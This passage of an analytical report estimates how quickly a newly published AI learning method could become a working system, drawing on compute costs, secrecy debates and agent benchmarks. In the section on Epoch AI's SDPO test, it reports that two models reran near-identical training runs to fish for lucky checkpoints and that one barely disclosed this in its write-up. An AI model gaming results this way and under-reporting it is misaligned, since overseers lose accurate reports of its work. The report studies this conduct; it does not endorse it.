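Research on new ways of learning is also fairly open. Google published its Titans and Nested Learning designs, and MIT researchers published SEAL. This may not last. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Outsiders can't tell whether Google has since made any of its published designs work at full scale.

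Companies can withhold papers more easily than they can keep staff from leaving. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't generally let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers that summer. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still apply to people who leave. That September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. But a court can order someone to return files much more easily than it can stop them from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

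Britain allows tighter restrictions. According to Business Insider, Google DeepMind has used agreements that bar some departing staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year. Followers in this field are often four to eight months behind, so much of what those people know will be out of date by the time they start.

### Should a developer keep a new method secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that it gives the first developer time to test its system. A company that is well ahead can slow down without a rival overtaking it. If it publishes the method, anyone can start building immediately, including groups that won't test anything.

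This only helps if the company uses the time for safety work, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was doing so. Independent researchers couldn't study the method's faults or develop defences, and governments wouldn't know they needed to prepare. The company might also be wrong about how dangerous its system is, and few people could correct it.

A developer could try to compromise by publishing its safety results but not its method. Outsiders would then see some of the danger, but rivals would also learn that the method works. Judging by GPT-3, such news can save a competitor months. Some researchers concerned about risk thought OpenAI should have withheld the GPT-3 paper rather than the model, because the paper showed everyone the benefits of scale.

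Sharing a warning with a government or a few outside testers would reveal less than publishing it. But the public would have to rely on a small group's judgment, and each additional person who knew the secret could leak it.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that if word got out about how a brain-like AI worked, progress would be so fast that there would be no time to do anything useful. But if the method stayed secret, there could be no public evaluation of its risks and no broad research on making it safe. He can imagine a deliberate slowdown only if one group is far ahead, keeps its algorithm extremely secret and spends its lead on careful testing. He expects that to gain months at best.

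Cottier's figure of six months and Mansfield's of about a year are broadly consistent with this, though neither studied a secret guarded as closely as a company would guard a path to superintelligence. Wartime secrecy wasn't much more effective. Soviet intelligence learned of Western research on the atomic bomb by September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project officially began.

Secrecy may also come too late. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. They would have no reason to hide an idea that seemed unimportant, so the main idea might be public for years before a developer realised its value. The developer could then conceal only the last steps and the fact that they worked. Byrnes considers regulation of such early research so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing.

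### Could a cheap method be contained?

Byrnes thinks that once the new method is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. His estimate of the compute needed is so low that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

The laser is a partial counterexample. It cost no more than £2,000, yet laboratories with the money, the papers and relevant experience failed to build one without help. A cheap method could also depend on know-how that only a few people have. But if somebody released working code, most of that barrier would disappear, because users could run the code without understanding why it worked. If experiments were cheap, other groups could also find the missing details quickly by trial and error.

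The number of groups that could use the method depends mostly on whether Byrnes is right about compute. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of compute, the training run he imagines would cost around $13,000. If the first version needs 1,000 lifetimes' worth, as Greenblatt thinks it might, it would cost

$$1{,}000 \times \$200{,}000 = \$200 \text{ million}$$

If the project needed trials and other computing in the same proportion as OPT-175B did, it would cost $700 million in total. That would rule out nearly everyone except large companies, governments and the best-funded start-ups. A government could realistically keep track of a group that small.

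The barrier would fall every year as chips became cheaper and developers found ways to use less compute. If the price of a lifetime's worth of compute fell to $30,000, that alone would cut the cost of the $700 million project to about $105 million. Compute limits would therefore delay most groups rather than stop them, and keeping the efficiency improvements secret would lengthen the delay.

The value of stealing a secret also depends on how much compute is needed to use it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will probably matter more if the scaling hypothesis is false, that is, if present methods plus more compute won't be enough. A thief who learns how to do a $10 billion training run still needs $10 billion. But if the missing piece is a compact algorithm, a few pages of notes or one well-informed employee could give a rival most of what it needs.

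## How long would the gap be for a new learning method now?

AI techniques that eventually worked have typically taken about four years from publication to a useful system. Developers now have far more computing power than in most of those cases, and AI agents do much of their programming. A new learning method that fits into current models might therefore take about a year, while one that needs new software and data might still take more than three.

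### Has the scaling already happened?

Scott Alexander argues that a new paradigm would catch on faster than the Transformer did. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he expects any leading developer willing to bet on it to quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

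The cost of compute supports him. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and if training achieves 40% of that, the same run would take

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{23}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 208{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

About 1,240 chips could do this in a week. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $420,000. OpenAI took almost three years after the Transformer paper to reach that scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

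But a shortage of chips caused only part of the delay. Large companies could have afforded the GPT-3 run earlier, but they had little reason to expect it to work. Cheap compute makes it less expensive to try a new method, but a company still has to want to try it. Alexander expects companies to hold off until LLMs stall, and then to spend a few confused months testing the proposals they already have.

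Existing chips might also suit a new method badly. They are best at multiplying large blocks of numbers in parallel, which suits the Transformer but could suit continual learning less well. Many users of an LLM share one set of weights, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. If each user's copy learned separately, most of that saving would disappear. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight, a single user's copy would fill the memory of 13 H100s. Developers could limit the learning to a small set of extra weights, but each copy could then learn less.

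The right data might not exist either. Developers would have to build environments where a system that learns by acting can practice, and some kinds of experience would still take months to collect.

### Testing a method that only works at scale

A small test can also understate a method's benefit. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable advances have shown most of their benefit only with a lot of compute. His team added three improvements that work at any scale to a network with 165 million weights. Together they helped about as much as using 3.5 times the compute, whereas he estimates that the Transformer's benefit at large scale is equal to 10 to 50 times the compute. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory published in 2019, did little for the small models of the time, which rarely ran short of memory, but became important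 as models grew.

The team tested only one small network and measured only how well it predicted text, so the experiments can't establish a general rule. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson thinks this is a fair point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. Two hundred of them could do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a week at the same 40% efficiency, roughly 1,200 times the compute used for all the training in the original Transformer paper. So a large company that tested whether a method improves with scale could find out within weeks that it does.

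### Inventing a method and making one work

AI agents could shorten the gap by doing the engineering, or even finding the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of both abilities, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

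On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training considerably, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

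The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the original score.

If thinking of the idea had been the only difficulty, access to the paper should have been enough. The idea clearly helped, since Astra did better than the models that started from nothing, but turning it into a working system was also hard. These results come from one method and a handful of runs, so the percentages could be quite different for another paper.

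Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few failed experiments, even though the method works. Developers who use agents to screen new learning methods could reject good ones for the same reason.

Agents also produced no fundamentally new method in a contest run by the AI company Prime Intellect. They had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but the winning changes all resembled published methods.

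Longer projects expose a further weakness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power. The agents did the engineering, but both of their papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the researchers repeated one of the tests. Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

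Implementing a published method is easier than this in one respect, because the paper gives a result to aim for. But methods often break when developers scale them up, as Muon did. Somebody then has to work out what to try next, which is what the agents did worst.

### Reproducing published papers

Three benchmarks from September and October 2026 test how well agents can rebuild other people's work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents had to reproduce the cheapest version of each paper's main result from whatever its authors released. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 reproduction tasks from a range of scientific fields. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses code from computer-science papers with the main contribution deleted. Agents had five hours to write a replacement that beat the original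 on every measure, including on cases they hadn't seen.

| Benchmark | Task | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Use the released code, data and weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| | Train the model again from released code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| | Write the code from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Fully reproduce the paper | Claude Fable 5.1 | 13% |
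| Mang and colleagues | Beat the deleted code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Salunkhe and colleagues tested only four models, none of them among the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People also fail to reproduce papers fairly often. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

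Agents often failed because they didn't check their work, even when they could write the code. In Salunkhe and colleagues' tests, the most common mistake was to write the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In *PAPERBENCHX*, models averaged about 62% for building and running experiments but 43% for reproducing and verifying the key results.

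Better habits may be fairly easy to teach. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to direct a much larger coding agent in reproducing a figure from a paper within an hour. On papers from fields outside its training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, though the average improvement was small.

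Agents sometimes improve on what they are rebuilding. One task set by Mang and colleagues involved looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 made the server's replies much smaller using a trick that disk arrays use to recover data from failed disks. No other successful agent reduced their size nearly as much. However, 16 of the 48 tasks were not passed by any agent.

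Attempts are cheap enough that even a low success rate could help companies notice new ideas. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 H100-hours per paper, or $192 at $2 an hour. Spending that on all 3,414 NeurIPS papers in their collection would cost about $660,000, excluding the cost of using the AI models. Some papers would need more computing time, and many attempts would fail. The company would get a list of claims that hold up on small problems, but would still have to work out which one mattered.

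### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures cover work that is closer to getting a method running on a large scale. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) cautions that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

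Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. The figure for building research infrastructure was 43%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A learning method that needed new software would depend heavily on the kinds of work agents do least well.

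Agents are more useful when the recipe already exists. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. A new learning method would be one of those shifts, at least until somebody works out the recipe.

People still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that one of them said the main idea for GPT-6.2 Astra was theirs but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A new method would need many such changes, so agents could save time even without inventing anything.

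### Training runs and releases

Faster programming doesn't shorten a training run that already uses all its chips. Josephson gives the size of two large runs from 2024, and dividing each size by the number of chips used gives the run's approximate length.

| Model | Chip-hours | Chips | Length if all ran continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 2,048 | 57 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 16,384 | 78 days |

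Leading American companies rarely publish these figures for their newest models, so two to three months is an assumption for 2026. Developers have a good reason not to let training runs get much longer, because if methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a year-long run would finish with methods far behind the newest ones.

Muon is the example with the clearest dates for a method going from a small test to a full training run. It went from its first record on a small model to Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 in nine months, even though Moonshot already had everything else it needed.

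New models now come out much more often than that. AI Stats lists GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives 26 June as the release date of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. These releases were about two months apart on average. In Epoch AI's records, by contrast, no model beat the GPT-4 of March 2023 for almost a year.

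A developer can produce a new release by training an existing model further, so releases two months apart don't imply a full training run every two months. Frequent releases shorten the wait for a method that developers can add late in training, but one that has to be there from the start can't be used until the next full run.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it also varies. It was at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview and about seven months for GPT-4. Governments can add to the delay. In June 2026, a US export-control directive made Fable 5 unavailable to the public, Buntz reports, and OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners.

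### An estimate for three kinds of method

The wait has five stages, and their lengths depend on the method. The table gives a central guess for each stage in months, with a plausible range in brackets. These are this report's own estimates, based on the evidence above, and the totals add them up. The estimates apply only to a published method that eventually works.

| Stage | Runs on a few chips | Fits into present models | Needs new software and data |
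|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the idea | 24 (3–60) | 1 (0–6) | 12 (3–36) |
| Reproducing it on a small scale | 3 (1–12) | 1 (0.5–2) | 4 (2–12) |
| Testing it at rising scale | 3 (0–12) | 4 (2–6) | 18 (9–36) |
| Full training run | 0.5 (0.5–2) | 3 (2–9) | 4 (2–9) |
| Release | 1 (0–6) | 2 (1.5–7) | 3 (1.5–7) |
| **Total** | **31.5 (4.5–92)** | **11 (6–30)** | **41 (17.5–100)** |

The noticing stage lasts until a group that can finish the job starts work. The implementation lag excludes the release stage and is 30.5, 9 and 38 months in the three cases. The total ranges are too wide because their ends assume that the stages all go either as well as possible or as badly as possible.

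**A method that runs on a few chips** is the kind Byrnes expects, and it does everything worse than an LLM until it is nearly finished. Noticing the method takes about three-quarters of the total time. Diffusion took more than five years to reach its breakthrough, but the guess of two years for this step assumes that more researchers and cheaper experiments have shortened such waits. The remaining work takes seven or eight months, which fits Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years once the method does something impressive. The half-month training run also follows Byrnes, who argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers would speed up the algorithm early on, because nobody would wait for a year-long run if a few months of work could make it much shorter.

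**A method that fits into present models** might be a better optimiser or a memory component that developers can add to an LLM. They can measure the benefit within days, so they would notice the method quickly. Testing at increasing scale is normally the longest stage. Going from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP in tenfold steps takes six runs, or 18 weeks at three weeks per run, including repairs. The full run takes almost as long, with two months for the main training and one for the later stages. Including the wait, the full run could take nine months if the method just missed the previous one. Muon took seven months from write-up to release, which is near the bottom of the range for the whole gap.

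**A method that needs new software and data.** Suppose a well-known laboratory proposes a system that learns by acting and keeps changing its weights after release. People would hear about it immediately, but it might take a year for anyone to commit serious money. Testing at increasing scale would then take 18 months, at a guess. That is 44% of the total, because this stage includes writing the software and building the practice environments. The guess is a little less than the 22 months between the 2020 diffusion paper and DALL·E 2, and about half the time between the release of ImageNet and AlexNet. It would be too short if the system had to learn from events that take years to unfold.

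These guesses assume agents about as good as those of late 2026. If better agents halved the time for reproducing and testing but changed nothing else, the totals would fall to 28.5, 8.5 and 30 months. Halving is optimistic, because some of the testing time is spent waiting for runs to finish. A stall in LLM progress could shorten the gap more. If it led every developer to look for alternatives and cut the time to notice the method to three months, the method that runs on a few chips would take 10.5 months instead of 31.5.

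The longer figure also overstates how much warning people would get. For the first two years, the paper would be one of thousands, and nobody able to turn the method into a useful system would have started trying. Once a capable group started, it would have a useful system in six or seven months.
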